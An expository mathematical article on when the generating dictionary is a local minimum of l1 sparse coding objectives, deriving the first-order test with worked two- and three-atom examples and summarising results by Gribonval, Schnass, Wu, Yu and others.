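# When the true dictionary is a local minimum of an l1 sparse coding objective

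## The dictionary learning problem and what a local minimum tells you

Dictionary learning methods model each data vector (a patch of an image, a snippet of sound, a gene-expression profile) as a weighted sum of a few directions from a fixed collection. The collection is called the dictionary, and its directions are called atoms. The goal is to recover the dictionary from the data alone. Many papers call this task sparse coding because most of the weights are zero. The usual approach is to minimise the l1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. The dictionary that produced the data does not always minimise this sum, even among dictionaries very close to it.

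### The generating model

In the noiseless version of the problem, every sample $y$ is a vector of $d$ numbers with

$$y = D_0 x .$$

Here $D_0$ is the reference dictionary, a matrix with $d$ rows and $K$ columns. Its columns $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the atoms, each of length one. The vector $x$, also called the code, holds $K$ coefficients that give the amount of each atom in the sample. Most of them are zero. $N$ samples placed side by side form a matrix $Y = D_0 X$. The learner sees $Y$ but not $D_0$ or $X$.

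We can draw this in two dimensions with the atoms $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$. A sample that uses only $a_1$ lies on the horizontal axis, and a sample that uses only $a_2$ lies on a second line through the origin, about 53 degrees away. Samples that use both atoms land between the lines. A plot of a thousand samples therefore looks like a tilted cross with scattered points around it, and learning the dictionary means finding the directions of the two lines from these samples.

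The inner product of these two atoms is 0.6. The largest absolute inner product between two different atoms is the coherence of the dictionary, written $\mu$. It is 0 when all atoms are at right angles and approaches 1 when two of them nearly coincide. A complete dictionary has as many atoms as dimensions ($K = d$) and forms a basis, so each sample has exactly one code, $x = D_0^{-1} y$. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than dimensions, so infinitely many codes reproduce the same sample. Overcomplete dictionaries are common in practice. In image processing, a typical dictionary has 256 atoms for patches of 8 by 8 pixels, which have 64 dimensions.

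### Two objectives

The learner needs a score for candidate dictionaries. Gribonval and Schnass (2009), in *Dictionary Identification*, analysed one that demands exact reconstruction. Write every sample with the candidate's atoms at the smallest possible l1 norm, then average the norms over the samples:

$$\min_{D}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x_i:\ D x_i = y_i} \|x_i\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } \|a_k\|_2 = 1 \text{ for every atom.}$$

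This is the equality-constrained l1 objective. For a complete dictionary $D$, the only coefficient vector that reproduces $y_i$ exactly is $D^{-1} y_i$, so the objective is the average of $\|D^{-1} y_i\|_1$.

Real data contain noise, and exact reconstruction would then force the code to reproduce the noise too. The Lasso objective tolerates some error and charges for it:

$$\min_{D}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{x_i}\ \Big( \tfrac{1}{2}\|y_i - D x_i\|_2^2 + \lambda \|x_i\|_1 \Big),$$

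again with unit-length atoms. The penalty $\lambda > 0$ sets the exchange rate between accuracy and sparsity. Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014), in *Sparse and spurious*, studied this version, which widely used software minimises. Because the penalty shrinks even correct coefficients, one should expect its minimum near $D_0$ and not exactly on it.

Neither problem would make sense without the length constraint. Multiplying every atom by 10 and dividing every coefficient by 10 leaves the reconstruction unchanged but reduces the l1 norm by a factor of ten. An optimiser could repeat this forever, driving the score towards zero without learning anything about the data. Fixing the length of the atoms at one prevents this. A cap on the length would also work, because the optimum is at the cap.

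To see what the equality-constrained objective favors, we can compare its value at the true dictionary, made of the two atoms above, with its value at a wrong one that keeps $a_1$ but replaces $a_2$ with $(0, 1)$.

| True coefficients | Sample | l1 norm, true dictionary | l1 norm, wrong dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1.4 |
| (1, 1) | (1.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2.4 |
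| (1, −1) | (0.4, −0.8) | 2 | 1.2 |

The two samples that use a single atom contribute a total of 2 to the l1 objective under the true dictionary and 2.4 under the wrong one. The two that use both atoms contribute 4 under the true dictionary and 3.6 under the wrong one. With one sample of each kind, both dictionaries total 6. The true dictionary has the lower total if we add more single-atom samples, but the higher total if we instead add more pairs of two-atom samples. The first-order test makes the same comparison for very small tilts of the atoms.

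### Why l1, and why the problem is still hard

A code is sparse if it has few nonzero entries, but finding the code with the fewest is NP-hard in general for an overcomplete dictionary, even for one sample. Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) explain this in their review, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. They describe the l1 problem as, in some sense, the closest convex problem to minimising the number of nonzeros, and linear programming can solve it. When the dictionary is known, l1 minimisation often recovers the true code. It does so exactly if the code has fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$ nonzeros, where $\mu$ is the dictionary's coherence. For example, a coherence of 0.1 allows up to five active atoms.

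Counting nonzero coefficients is also a poor guide for adjusting the dictionary. Tilting one atom of a basis by a tiny angle in a generic direction turns the zero coefficients into tiny nonzero numbers in every sample that uses the atom, so the count jumps by as much as it would for a large tilt. The count therefore has no slope for an optimiser to follow, whereas the l1 norm grows or shrinks in proportion to the tilt. Noise also turns zero coefficients into nonzero ones, which is partly why Gribonval and Schnass reject the counting criterion.

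When the dictionary is unknown, the problem is not convex even with an l1 objective, because the constraint $Y = DX$ multiplies two unknowns. If $(D, X)$ is a solution, then so is $(-D, -X)$, which has the same product and the same objective value. In a convex problem, the average of two solutions would also be a solution. Here the average is a pair of zero matrices, which does not reproduce the data.

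Flipping the sign of an atom and its coefficients changes neither the data nor the objective, and neither does reordering the atoms along with their coefficients. Geng, Wang and Wright (2011), in *On the Local Correctness of ℓ1-minimization for Dictionary Learning*, note that every solution therefore belongs to a class of $2^K K!$ equivalent ones, which is 8 for two atoms and more than 3.7 billion for ten. No amount of data can distinguish between them, so a dictionary can only be recovered up to order and signs. The equivalent solutions are isolated points, so an analysis near $D_0$ can ignore the others.

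### Three separate questions

Because the objective has so many local minima, asking whether l1 minimisation finds the true dictionary raises three questions: whether the true dictionary is a local minimum, whether it is the global minimum or even the only local minimum, and whether a particular algorithm reaches it. People conflate these questions, but the answers can differ.

The reference dictionary $D_0$ is locally identifiable if it is a local minimum of the objective, so that no dictionary in some small neighbourhood has a lower objective value. Wu and Yu (2018) use this definition in *Local Identifiability of l1-minimization Dictionary Learning*. It is a minimal requirement. If $D_0$ meets it, a descent method with a good enough starting point can recover $D_0$, but the definition does not specify how good that starting point must be.

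Learning that $D_0$ is not a local minimum is much more informative. It means that dictionaries arbitrarily close to $D_0$ score lower than $D_0$ does, so an optimiser started at $D_0$ will move away once it finds a downhill direction. More restarts or a better initialisation cannot fix this, because $D_0$ is not a global minimum either, and the better the optimiser minimises the objective, the more surely it ends up somewhere else. Wu and Yu tested this by generating batches of 2,000 samples from a known dictionary of ten atoms, starting a standard alternating-minimisation program at that dictionary, and measuring how far the program drifted. For Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients (defined below), the boundary between staying and drifting agreed well with the one their theory predicts.

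If the true dictionary is not a local minimum, minimising the l1 objective won't recover it, even though the samples may contain enough information to identify it. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) proved that for any invertible square dictionary, however coherent, on the order of $K \log K$ random samples determine the factorisation uniquely among those that are at least as sparse, provided the coefficients are sparse enough.

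Whether the true dictionary is a local minimum matters to people who interpret neural networks, because they train sparse autoencoders, often with an l1 penalty, on a network's internal activations and treat the learned atoms as the concepts the network uses. If minimizing the l1 objective moves the dictionary away from the true directions even when training starts there, a well-trained dictionary may contain neat, sparse atoms that the network does not use.

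Global questions are harder. Wang, Wu and Yu (2019), in *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in ℓ1-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning*, distinguish a weaker condition, that $D_0$ is a global minimum, from a stricter one, that every local minimum equals $D_0$ up to order and signs. Only the stricter condition makes the choice of initialisation unimportant. They also give a simple data-generating model in which the true dictionary is a local minimum of the l1 objective but not the global one. A two-dimensional experiment by Gribonval and Schnass was more encouraging. They drew 1,000 samples from two nearly perpendicular atoms, with each coefficient nonzero with probability 0.7, and plotted the l1 score against the angles of the two candidate atoms. The only minima were the true pair and the same pair in swapped order, even though about half of the samples used both atoms. However, there is very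 little room for spurious minima in two dimensions.

Whether an algorithm finds the true dictionary depends on the algorithm as well as on the objective. Most practical methods alternate between updating the codes and updating the dictionary, and they can stop at a spurious local minimum even when the true dictionary is also a local minimum. Other methods avoid this descent. For example, Spielman and colleagues recover a complete dictionary by solving a series of linear programs, each designed to find one sparse row of the coefficient matrix. Their guarantee covers samples with up to roughly $\sqrt{K}$ active atoms.

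### Where the local question came from

The dictionary learning problem comes from both the study of vision and blind source separation. In the 1990s, vision researchers found that dictionaries fitted to represent natural images sparsely resemble the receptive fields of cells in the visual cortex. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) extended this work to dictionaries with more atoms than dimensions. Blind source separation is the task of unmixing several signals, such as voices in a room, from recordings that each contain a blend of them. In this setting, the rows of $X$ are the sources over time and the dictionary describes the mixing. The l1 cost that Gribonval and Schnass analysed comes from blind source separation, where the problem of unknown order and signs was already familiar.

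Early theoretical work studied when the data admit only one sparse factorisation. Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that the dictionary is unique under suitable but demanding conditions. As restated by Hillar and Sommer (2011) in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, the theorem assumes $s+1$ samples from every possible set of $s$ active atoms, or $(s+1)\binom{K}{s}$ in total. For 100 atoms with 5 active at a time, that is about 450 million samples. Hillar and Sommer dropped the assumptions on the competing dictionaries, but their result uses even more samples. Later results use fewer. Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, need only on the order of $K^3/(K-s)^2$ well-spread samples for a complete dictionary, and *On the uniqueness and stability of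 dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) gives guarantees for data that cover only a polynomial number of the possible sets of active atoms.

Older identification procedures searched through combinations of atoms, and a few samples that were not sparse could make them fail. Gribonval and Schnass instead asked when the true dictionary is a local minimum of the $\ell_1$ criterion, which people could minimise in practice. They found that for a sufficiently incoherent basis and random sparse coefficients, a number of samples proportional to $K \log K$ is enough.

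### Two models of random coefficients

The randomness assumption matters because sparsity alone is not enough to make the true dictionary a local minimum. Geng and colleagues note, for example, that an atom that never occurs in the data cannot be recovered. The two dominant models in the literature both spread activity evenly over the atoms.

In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, each coefficient is independently nonzero with probability $p$, and nonzero coefficients follow a standard normal distribution. The number of active atoms varies around an average of $pK$. With $K = 10$ atoms and $p = 0.2$, the average is two, but about one sample in ten has no active atoms, and about 3% have five or more. These dense samples form the haze around the cross.

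In the s-sparse Gaussian model, every sample has exactly $s$ active atoms. Each set of $s$ atoms is equally likely, and the nonzero values are again Gaussian. The two models have the same average sparsity when $p = s/K$, but only the Bernoulli-Gaussian model produces unusually dense samples. With two atoms, every sample from the s-sparse model with $s = 1$ lies on one of the two lines, while one in nine nonzero samples from the Bernoulli-Gaussian model with $p = 0.2$ lies off both lines.

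Both models produce coefficients that are exactly zero, and the theory depends on these zeros. Minimising the l1 norm amounts to maximum likelihood under a Laplacian distribution, but a Laplacian coefficient is almost never exactly zero. Gribonval and Schnass point out that with Laplacian coefficients, the l1 minimum might be close to $D_0$ but could not equal it, no matter how many samples one collects.

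## Deriving the first-order test

With one sample of each kind, the true dictionary and the wrong one in the four-sample table both had a total l1 norm of 6. That compared the true dictionary with only one alternative, whose second atom was about 37 degrees from the true one. To show that the true dictionary is a local minimum, we have to compare it with every alternative within a small distance. When the dictionary is a basis, one finite calculation covers them all. We tilt the atoms slightly, expand the l1 objective to first order, and compare how much the tilt reduces some terms with how much it increases others.

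### Tilting the atoms

Let $D_0$ be a basis, and move to a nearby dictionary

$$D(t) = D_0 (I + tA),$$

where $t$ is a small number of either sign and $A$ is a $K \times K$ matrix. We can ignore terms of order $t^2$. Column $j$ of $A$ describes the movement of atom $j$, which becomes $a_j + t\sum_i A_{ij}\, a_i$. Since the atoms span the whole space, every possible movement corresponds to some $A$.

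The coefficients have to change too, because the new atoms must reproduce the same data:

$$D(t)^{-1} y = (I + tA)^{-1} x \approx (I - tA)\,x .$$

Coefficient $k$ becomes $x_k - t\sum_j A_{kj} x_j$. If atom $j$ now contains a small multiple of $a_k$, every sample that uses atom $j$ gets some extra $a_k$, and coefficient $k$ has to fall by the same amount.

The unit-length constraint restricts $A$. Write $M_{ij}$ for the inner product of atoms $i$ and $j$, so that $M_{jj} = 1$. The squared length of the tilted atom $j$ is $1 + 2t\sum_i M_{ij}A_{ij}$ to first order, and it stays at one only if

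$$A_{jj} = -\sum_{i \neq j} M_{ij} A_{ij}.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $A$ are therefore free, and they determine the diagonal. With orthonormal atoms the diagonal is zero, because tilting an atom slightly toward another does not change its length to first order. But when $a_i$ and $a_j$ have a positive inner product, adding a little of $a_i$ to $a_j$ lengthens $a_j$, so $a_j$ must be scaled back to length one and its coefficients grow in proportion. Subtracting a little of $a_i$ instead makes the coefficients smaller, which can give a wrong dictionary a lower l1 norm than the true one.

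Now add up the absolute values. A nonzero coefficient keeps its sign if $t$ is small enough, so its absolute value changes by $-t\,\mathrm{sign}(x_k)\sum_j A_{kj}x_j$. A zero coefficient has no sign to keep. Its absolute value rises from 0 to $|t|\,\big|\sum_{j\neq k} A_{kj}x_j\big|$ whichever way the atoms tilt. Writing $x_{kn}$ for coefficient $k$ in sample $n$, the total change in cost is

$$-\,t \sum_{k,n} \mathrm{sign}(x_{kn}) \sum_j A_{kj}x_{jn} \;+\; |t| \sum_k \sum_{n:\,x_{kn}=0} \Big|\sum_{j\neq k} A_{kj}x_{jn}\Big| .$$

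The first term is linear in $t$, so unless it vanishes, it lowers the cost for one sign of $t$ and raises it for the other. The second term comes entirely from coefficients that were zero, and it can only raise the cost. The true dictionary is a strict local minimum if the second term outweighs the first for every choice of off-diagonal entries. If the first term is larger for even one choice, some tilt lowers the cost.

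A single neighbourhood of $D_0$ works for every direction of tilt. Wang and colleagues show this using the elementary inequality $|x + e| \ge |x| + e\,\mathrm{sign}(x)$, which holds for every $e$, however large. The inequality implies that the actual cost can fall below the first-order estimate only by an amount of the order of the squared distance from $D_0$, which is negligible near $D_0$. A true dictionary that passes the first-order test is therefore a sharp local minimum, meaning that the cost rises at least linearly with distance in every direction.

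### Two atoms by hand

With two atoms the whole calculation fits on a page. Flip the sign of one atom if necessary, so that their inner product is $\mu \geq 0$. Now tilt only $a_2$, by setting $A_{12} = 1$ and $A_{21} = 0$. The length constraint gives $A_{22} = -\mu$ and $A_{11} = 0$, so the new coefficients are

$$x_1 - t x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad (1 + \mu t)\,x_2 .$$

A positive $t$ moves $a_2$ towards $a_1$, and a negative $t$ moves it away. The effect on the cost depends on which atoms a sample uses:

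- A sample that uses only $a_1$ costs the same as before.
- A sample that uses only $a_2$ changes by $\mu t|x_2| + |t||x_2|$, because it now needs a little of $a_1$ as well.
- A sample that uses both changes by $\mu t|x_2| - t\,x_2\,\mathrm{sign}(x_1)$.

Let $\|x^2\|_1$ be the sum of $|x_2|$ over all samples. Adding the changes shows that the cost rises for both signs of $t$ exactly when

$$\Big|\sum_n x_{2n}\,\mathrm{sign}(x_{1n}) - \mu\|x^2\|_1\Big| \;<\; \sum_{n:\,x_{1n}=0}|x_{2n}| .$$

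Tilting $a_1$ instead gives the same inequality with 1 and 2 swapped. If both inequalities hold, the true dictionary is a strict local minimum. Tilting both atoms at once needs no third test, because to first order it changes the objective by the sum of the two separate changes.

Take the same atoms as before, with $\mu = 0.6$, and six samples:

| Sample | x₁ | x₂ | x₂ · sign(x₁) | Size of x₂ where x₁ = 0 | x₁ · sign(x₂) | Size of x₁ where x₂ = 0 |
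|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | – |
| D | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | – |
| E | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 1 | – |
| F | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | – | −1 | – |
| Total | 6 (absolute) | 5.5 (absolute) | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

For tilts of $a_2$, the left side is $|0.5 - 0.6 \times 5.5| = 2.8$ and the right side is 4. For tilts of $a_1$, the left side is $|0 - 0.6 \times 6| = 3.6$ and the right side is again 4. Both inequalities hold, the second only narrowly, so the true dictionary is a strict local minimum.

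If one sign changes, so that sample E has coefficients $(1, -1)$, the left sides become 4.8 and 5.6 while the right sides stay at 4, and the true dictionary fails both tests. The number of zeros has not changed, so sparsity alone does not determine whether the dictionary passes. When two atoms point in similar directions, their difference is a short vector. Here $a_1 - a_2$ has length 0.89 and $a_1 + a_2$ has length 1.79, but the true code has $\ell_1$ norm 2 in both cases. The code for $a_1 - a_2$ therefore has a large $\ell_1$ norm relative to the sample's length, and a dictionary whose atoms overlap less can represent such samples with a smaller $\ell_1$ norm.

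The four samples in the earlier table also fail the test. Their coefficients $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ give $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ on the left and 1 on the right. The two dictionaries tied at a cost of 6, but the cost is lower between them, at about 5.86 when the second atom has an inner product of 1/3 with $a_1$. The true dictionary becomes a sharp local minimum only when there are more than three samples of each single-atom kind for every pair of two-atom samples $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$.

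### The general condition

For more than two atoms we need to substitute the diagonal of $A$ into the linear term and group what remains by rows. Row $k$ contains the numbers $A_{kj}$, which describe how much of atom $k$ leaks into each of the other atoms. The linear term multiplies this row by a vector $u_k$ with $K-1$ entries, one for each atom $j \neq k$:

$$u_k[j] = \sum_n \mathrm{sign}(x_{kn})\,x_{jn} \;-\; M_{kj}\,\|x^j\|_1 .$$

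The first part measures whether coefficient $j$ tends to share the sign of coefficient $k$ when both are active. The second part is the overlap of the two atoms, weighted by how much atom $j$ is used in the data. Wang and colleagues, who work with the expected value of the same quantity, describe it as the correlation between coefficients minus the collinearity of atoms. The two parts can cancel, as they partly did in sample E before the sign change.

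Write $z$ for row $k$ without its diagonal entry, and $\bar x_n$ for the code of sample $n$ without coefficient $k$. The comparison for this row is then the ratio

$$\rho_k = \sup_{z\neq 0}\ \frac{|\langle u_k, z\rangle|}{\sum_{n:\,x_{kn}=0} |\langle \bar x_n, z\rangle|} .$$

The numerator is the most that a tilt in direction $z$ can reduce the objective, and the denominator is how much the same tilt increases it by making zero coefficients nonzero. Both are sums over rows, so the ratio for any tilt is at most the largest ratio for a tilt of a single row. We can therefore check the atoms one at a time. The quantity $\rho_k$ concerns moving the other atoms towards or away from $a_k$, not moving $a_k$ itself.

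Gribonval and Schnass proved two theorems about this ratio:

- **Necessary condition (NC).** If the true dictionary with its codes is a local minimum, then $\rho_k \leq 1$ for every $k$.
- **Sufficient condition (SC).** If the dictionary is a basis and $\rho_k < 1$ for every $k$, then it is a strict local minimum.

An earlier paper, *Some recovery conditions for basis learning by L1-minimization*, gives a necessary condition and a sufficient condition when the dictionary is a basis. The necessary condition also covers overcomplete dictionaries, provided that the true codes have the smallest l1 norm among all codes that reproduce the data. The sufficient condition is harder to extend to overcomplete dictionaries.

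For a basis, the two conditions differ only when the largest ratio is exactly 1. Some tilt then leaves the cost unchanged to first order, so whether the true dictionary is a local minimum depends on second-order terms. If it is, it is not a sharp one. For ratios below 1, Wang and colleagues show that the guaranteed slope of the expected cost around the true dictionary is proportional to one minus their version of the ratio. At a ratio of 0.99, the true dictionary passes the test, but the guarantee allows the cost around it to be nearly flat in some direction.

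### The same condition as a picture

Computing $\rho_k$ from its definition means searching over all directions $z$. Linear-programming duality replaces this with a search for weights. Give every sample in which atom $k$ is off a weight $d_n$, and require that

$$\sum_{n:\,x_{kn}=0} d_n\,\bar x_n = u_k .$$

Among all the weights that satisfy this equation, choose the set whose largest absolute value is smallest. That value is $\rho_k$.

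Half of the proof takes one line. For any such weights and any $z$,

$$\langle u_k, z\rangle = \sum_n d_n\langle \bar x_n, z\rangle \;\leq\; \max_n|d_n| \,\sum_n|\langle \bar x_n, z\rangle| ,$$

so $\rho_k$ cannot exceed the largest weight. Strong duality supplies the other half, namely that some set of weights achieves equality.

The weights can be read as slopes of the absolute value function. Its graph has slope $-1$ to the left of zero and $+1$ to the right. At zero it has a corner, where a line of any slope between $-1$ and $1$ touches the graph without crossing it. The slope is therefore fixed for each nonzero coefficient but can be chosen for each zero coefficient. The vector $u_k$ is the combined contribution of the nonzero coefficients. The true dictionary passes the test if the zero coefficients can be given slopes strictly between $-1$ and $1$ whose combined contribution cancels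 $u_k$.

Gribonval and Schnass interpret this geometrically. The weight vectors with entries between $-1$ and $1$ form a hypercube with one dimension for each sample in which atom $k$ is off. Multiplying each weight by its $\bar x_n$ and summing the results projects the hypercube onto a convex polytope in $K-1$ dimensions, centred on the origin. The sufficient condition holds if every $u_k$ lies strictly inside its polytope. If some $u_k$ lies outside its polytope, the true dictionary is not a local minimum. With two atoms, the polytope is an interval whose half-length is the right side of the inequality derived by hand.

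With three atoms, the polytope is a polygon in the plane, and Gribonval and Schnass plotted two examples. Both use an orthonormal basis, so the overlap term vanishes and $u_k$ depends only on the coefficients. In the first example, they drew 20 Bernoulli-Gaussian samples with activity probability $p = 0.5$. $u_k$ fell inside the polygon for all three atoms, so the true basis was a strict local minimum. In the second, they drew 100 samples with $p = 0.9$. Despite the larger sample, $u_k$ fell outside the polygon, so the true basis was not a local minimum.

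The reason is that the polygon grows only with the samples in which atom $k$ is off. Both examples have ten of these on average, since $20 \times 0.5$ and $100 \times 0.1$ are both 10. The vector $u_k$ adds up the samples in which atom $k$ is on, about 10 in the first example and 90 in the second. A rough calculation from the model gives $u_k$ a typical length of 3.2 in the first example, where the polygon extends about 4 from the origin along each axis. In the second example, the typical length of $u_k$ is 12.7 and the polygon extends about 7.

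The second example failed the test because it had too few samples, not because data with $p = 0.9$ always defeat the l1 criterion. With random signs, the contributions to $u_k$ partly cancel, so its length grows like $\sqrt{N}$, whereas the polygon grows in proportion to $N$. By the same rough calculation, the polygon's size catches up with the length of $u_k$ at around 300 samples. Wu and Yu proved that with unlimited data an orthonormal basis passes for every $p$ below 1.

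The shape of the polygon also depends on sparsity. When Gribonval and Schnass drew 2,000 samples with $p = 0.1$, the polygon was nearly a square. Among the samples that don't use atom $k$, most of those that contribute anything use only one of the other two atoms, so they lie on an axis. With $p = 0.9$, the polygon was nearly a disc and somewhat smaller.

When the atoms overlap, the second part of $u_k$ is no longer zero, and it shifts $u_k$ by $M_{kj}\|x^j\|_1$ along each axis. If $u_k$ starts well inside the polytope, it can shift somewhat without leaving. Gribonval and Schnass quantify how far. Let $\alpha$ be the radius of the largest ball that fits inside every polytope, $\beta$ the greatest length of the coefficient part of $u_k$, and $\gamma$ the largest $\|x^j\|_1$. The true basis passes the test if, for every atom, the vector of its inner products with the other atoms is shorter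 than $(\alpha - \beta)/\gamma$. This condition is stricter than necessary because it treats every direction as the worst one, but it separates the dictionary from the coefficients, which makes it much easier to apply to random data.

### Why the zeros must be exact

The term in $|t|$ is the only one that always favours the true dictionary, and it comes entirely from coefficients that are exactly zero. If atom $k$ is active in every sample, the denominator of $\rho_k$ is zero and the cost has an ordinary slope in the directions that belong to row $k$. Unless $u_k$ is also zero, the cost decreases along one of those directions. One such atom, for example a constant offset shared by all the samples, is enough to cause this, even if all the others are very sparse.

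For the minimum to be sharp, the samples in which atom $k$ is off must span all $K-1$ remaining dimensions. Otherwise, some tilt of the dictionary makes no zero coefficient nonzero. Each atom must therefore be off in at least $K-1$ samples.

Laplacian coefficients have no exact zeros, so the cost has no corner at the true dictionary, and its slope there is almost never zero in a finite sample. This explains the remark by Gribonval and Schnass that with such coefficients the l1 minimum can be close to the true dictionary but not exactly at it.

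The distance between the minimum and the true dictionary depends on whether the atoms overlap. Wang and colleagues analyze a case with two orthonormal atoms and Laplacian coefficients without zeros. Among orthogonal dictionaries, the true one still has the lowest expected cost. Their formula implies that the cost is about 6% higher at a rotation of 45 degrees and that near the true dictionary it rises with the square of the angle. The expected cost is therefore smooth at its minimum, with no sharp corner, so the small random slope added by a finite sample shifts the minimum slightly. More data reduce this shift but don't eliminate it.

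When atoms overlap, the displacement remains even with unlimited data. If the coefficients are independent and have random signs, the first part of $u_k$ averages out, but the overlap part grows in proportion to the number of samples, so the expected cost has a nonzero slope at the true dictionary. The full likelihood of a basis also contains the logarithm of the dictionary's determinant, which the l1 cost leaves out. For independent Laplacian coefficients of equal scale, the slope of this term exactly cancels the slope due to overlap. The determinant has the same absolute value for all orthogonal dictionaries, so leaving it out makes no difference in the case that Wang and colleagues considered.

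If Gaussian coefficients have no zeros and equal variance in every direction, rotation doesn't change their distribution, so an orthonormal basis has the same expected objective value as every rotated version of itself. Wu and Yu therefore count the true dictionary as not locally identifiable when $p = 1$ or $s = K$. This tie would satisfy the weaker definition of a local minimum, in which no neighbour has a lower value, but Wu and Yu (2018) require a strict local minimum in the abstract of the published version.

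If the inactive coefficients are around 0.001 instead of exactly 0, the true dictionary fails the first-order test because the cost has no corner there. At a slightly larger scale, however, the cost still looks like a corner with a rounded tip. If the dictionary would have passed with exact zeros, the minimum moves by only about the size of those small coefficients. Smoothing the absolute value near zero, which Gribonval and Schnass describe as a standard numerical approach, rounds off the corner in the same way.

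### Computing the ratio

For a given basis and data set, the search for weights is a linear programme, which standard software solves. For each atom $k$:

$$\min_{\tau,\,d}\ \tau \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{n:\,x_{kn}=0} d_n\bar x_n = u_k,\qquad -\tau \leq d_n \leq \tau .$$

The optimal $\tau$ is $\rho_k$, and the largest of the $K$ values determines the test result. With 10 atoms, 2,000 samples and $p = 0.2$, each programme has about 1,600 weights and nine equations. If a programme has no solution, the ratio is infinite and the true dictionary fails the test.

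The codes come from multiplying the data by $D_0^{-1}$. Rounding errors turn some exact zeros into numbers like $10^{-16}$, so one has to set these back to zero before building the programmes. Otherwise the computer treats inactive atoms as active, and the true dictionary fails the test because of rounding error alone.

A quicker check sometimes settles the matter without any optimisation. Every direction $z$ gives a lower bound on $\rho_k$, so a single direction with a ratio above 1 is enough to reject the true dictionary. The simplest directions tilt one atom at a time. For each ordered pair of atoms they give the two-atom inequality again, with $M_{kj}$ in place of $\mu$:

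$$\Big|\sum_n x_{jn}\,\mathrm{sign}(x_{kn}) - M_{kj}\|x^j\|_1\Big| < \sum_{n:\,x_{kn}=0}|x_{jn}| .$$

The true dictionary can pass all of these pairwise tests and still fail the full test, because tilting two atoms together can lower the objective even when tilting either one alone does not. Suppose there are three orthonormal atoms and three samples with coefficients $(0, 1, 1)$, $(0, 1, -1)$ and $(1, 1.5, 1.5)$. For the first atom, $u_1 = (1.5, 1.5)$. Tilting either of the other atoms alone saves 1.5 and adds 2, so both pairwise tests for this atom succeed. Tilting both equally saves 3 but still adds only 2, because their contributions to the first coefficient cancel in the second sample. The ratio of the amount saved to the amount added is 1.5, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum.

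## Running the test on random sparse coefficients

Computing the ratio $\rho_k$ requires the true code of every sample, so each result applies to only one data set. If the coefficients follow one of the two random models, most of the sample-specific detail averages out as the number of samples grows. Wu and Yu showed that when the dictionary is a basis and data is unlimited, the result depends only on the sparsity of the coefficients and the inner products between the atoms.

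### What remains after averaging

Divide the numerator and the denominator of $\rho_k$ by the number of samples $N$, and let $N$ grow. Both become expected values.

The first part of $u_k$ averages out in the numerator because the coefficients have random signs, so only the overlap part remains. If $m_k$ is the vector of the $K-1$ inner products between atom $k$ and the other atoms, the numerator per sample becomes $\mathbb{E}|x_j|\cdot|\langle m_k, z\rangle|$.

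The denominator includes only samples in which atom $k$ is off. Suppose we know which other atoms are active in such a sample. The sum $\sum_j z_j x_j$ then adds independent Gaussian numbers, so it is Gaussian too, and its standard deviation is the Euclidean length of the active entries of $z$. Its average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times that length. Averaging over all possible sets of active atoms gives the expected size of a random sparse projection of $z$. Wu and Yu turn this into a norm, which up to notation is

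$$R(z) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\sum_{j\neq k} z_j x_j|\ \big|\ x_k = 0\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\,|x_j|\ \big|\ x_k = 0\big]} .$$

The division only sets the scale, so that a $z$ with a single entry equal to 1 has norm 1. Putting the pieces together,

$$\rho_k \;\to\; \frac{1}{q}\,\max_{z \neq 0} \frac{|\langle m_k, z\rangle|}{R(z)},$$

where $q$ is the probability that atom $k$ is off in a sample that uses some other given atom. In the Bernoulli-Gaussian model, atoms switch on independently, so $q = 1-p$. In the s-sparse model, the sample has $s-1$ further active atoms spread evenly over $K-1$ places, so $q = 1 - \frac{s-1}{K-1}$.

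The maximum in this formula is the dual norm of $m_k$, written $R^*(m_k)$. It is the largest ratio, over all tilts $z$, of the decrease in the $\ell_1$ norm from the active coefficients, $\langle m_k, z\rangle$, to the increase from making the zero coefficient of atom $k$ nonzero, $R(z)$. The factor $q$ enters because the increase occurs only in samples where atom $k$ is off, while the decrease occurs in every sample that uses the tilted atoms.

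### The theorem

Wu and Yu proved that, with unlimited data, the true basis is locally identifiable if every atom satisfies

$$R^*(m_k) < 1-p \quad\text{(Bernoulli-Gaussian)}, \qquad R^*(m_k) < 1-\frac{s-1}{K-1}\quad\text{(s-sparse)} .$$

If the dual norm exceeds the limit for even one atom, the true basis is not a local minimum. Wu and Yu leave open the case where the largest dual norm equals the limit. Wang and colleagues later extended the result to many other coefficient distributions.

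Denser coefficients raise the left side of the inequality and lower the right side. If only one atom is active at a time, $R(z)$ is the sum of the absolute entries of $z$, and $R^*(m_k)$ is the largest absolute entry of $m_k$. If all the other atoms are active, $R(z)$ and $R^*(m_k)$ are the Euclidean lengths of $z$ and $m_k$. Between these extremes, $R^*(m_k)$ rises as more atoms become active.

Because the dual norm always lies between the largest entry and the Euclidean length, two quick checks follow:

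- If any two atoms have an absolute inner product above $q$, the true basis fails.
- If the Euclidean length of every $m_k$ is below $q$, the true basis passes.

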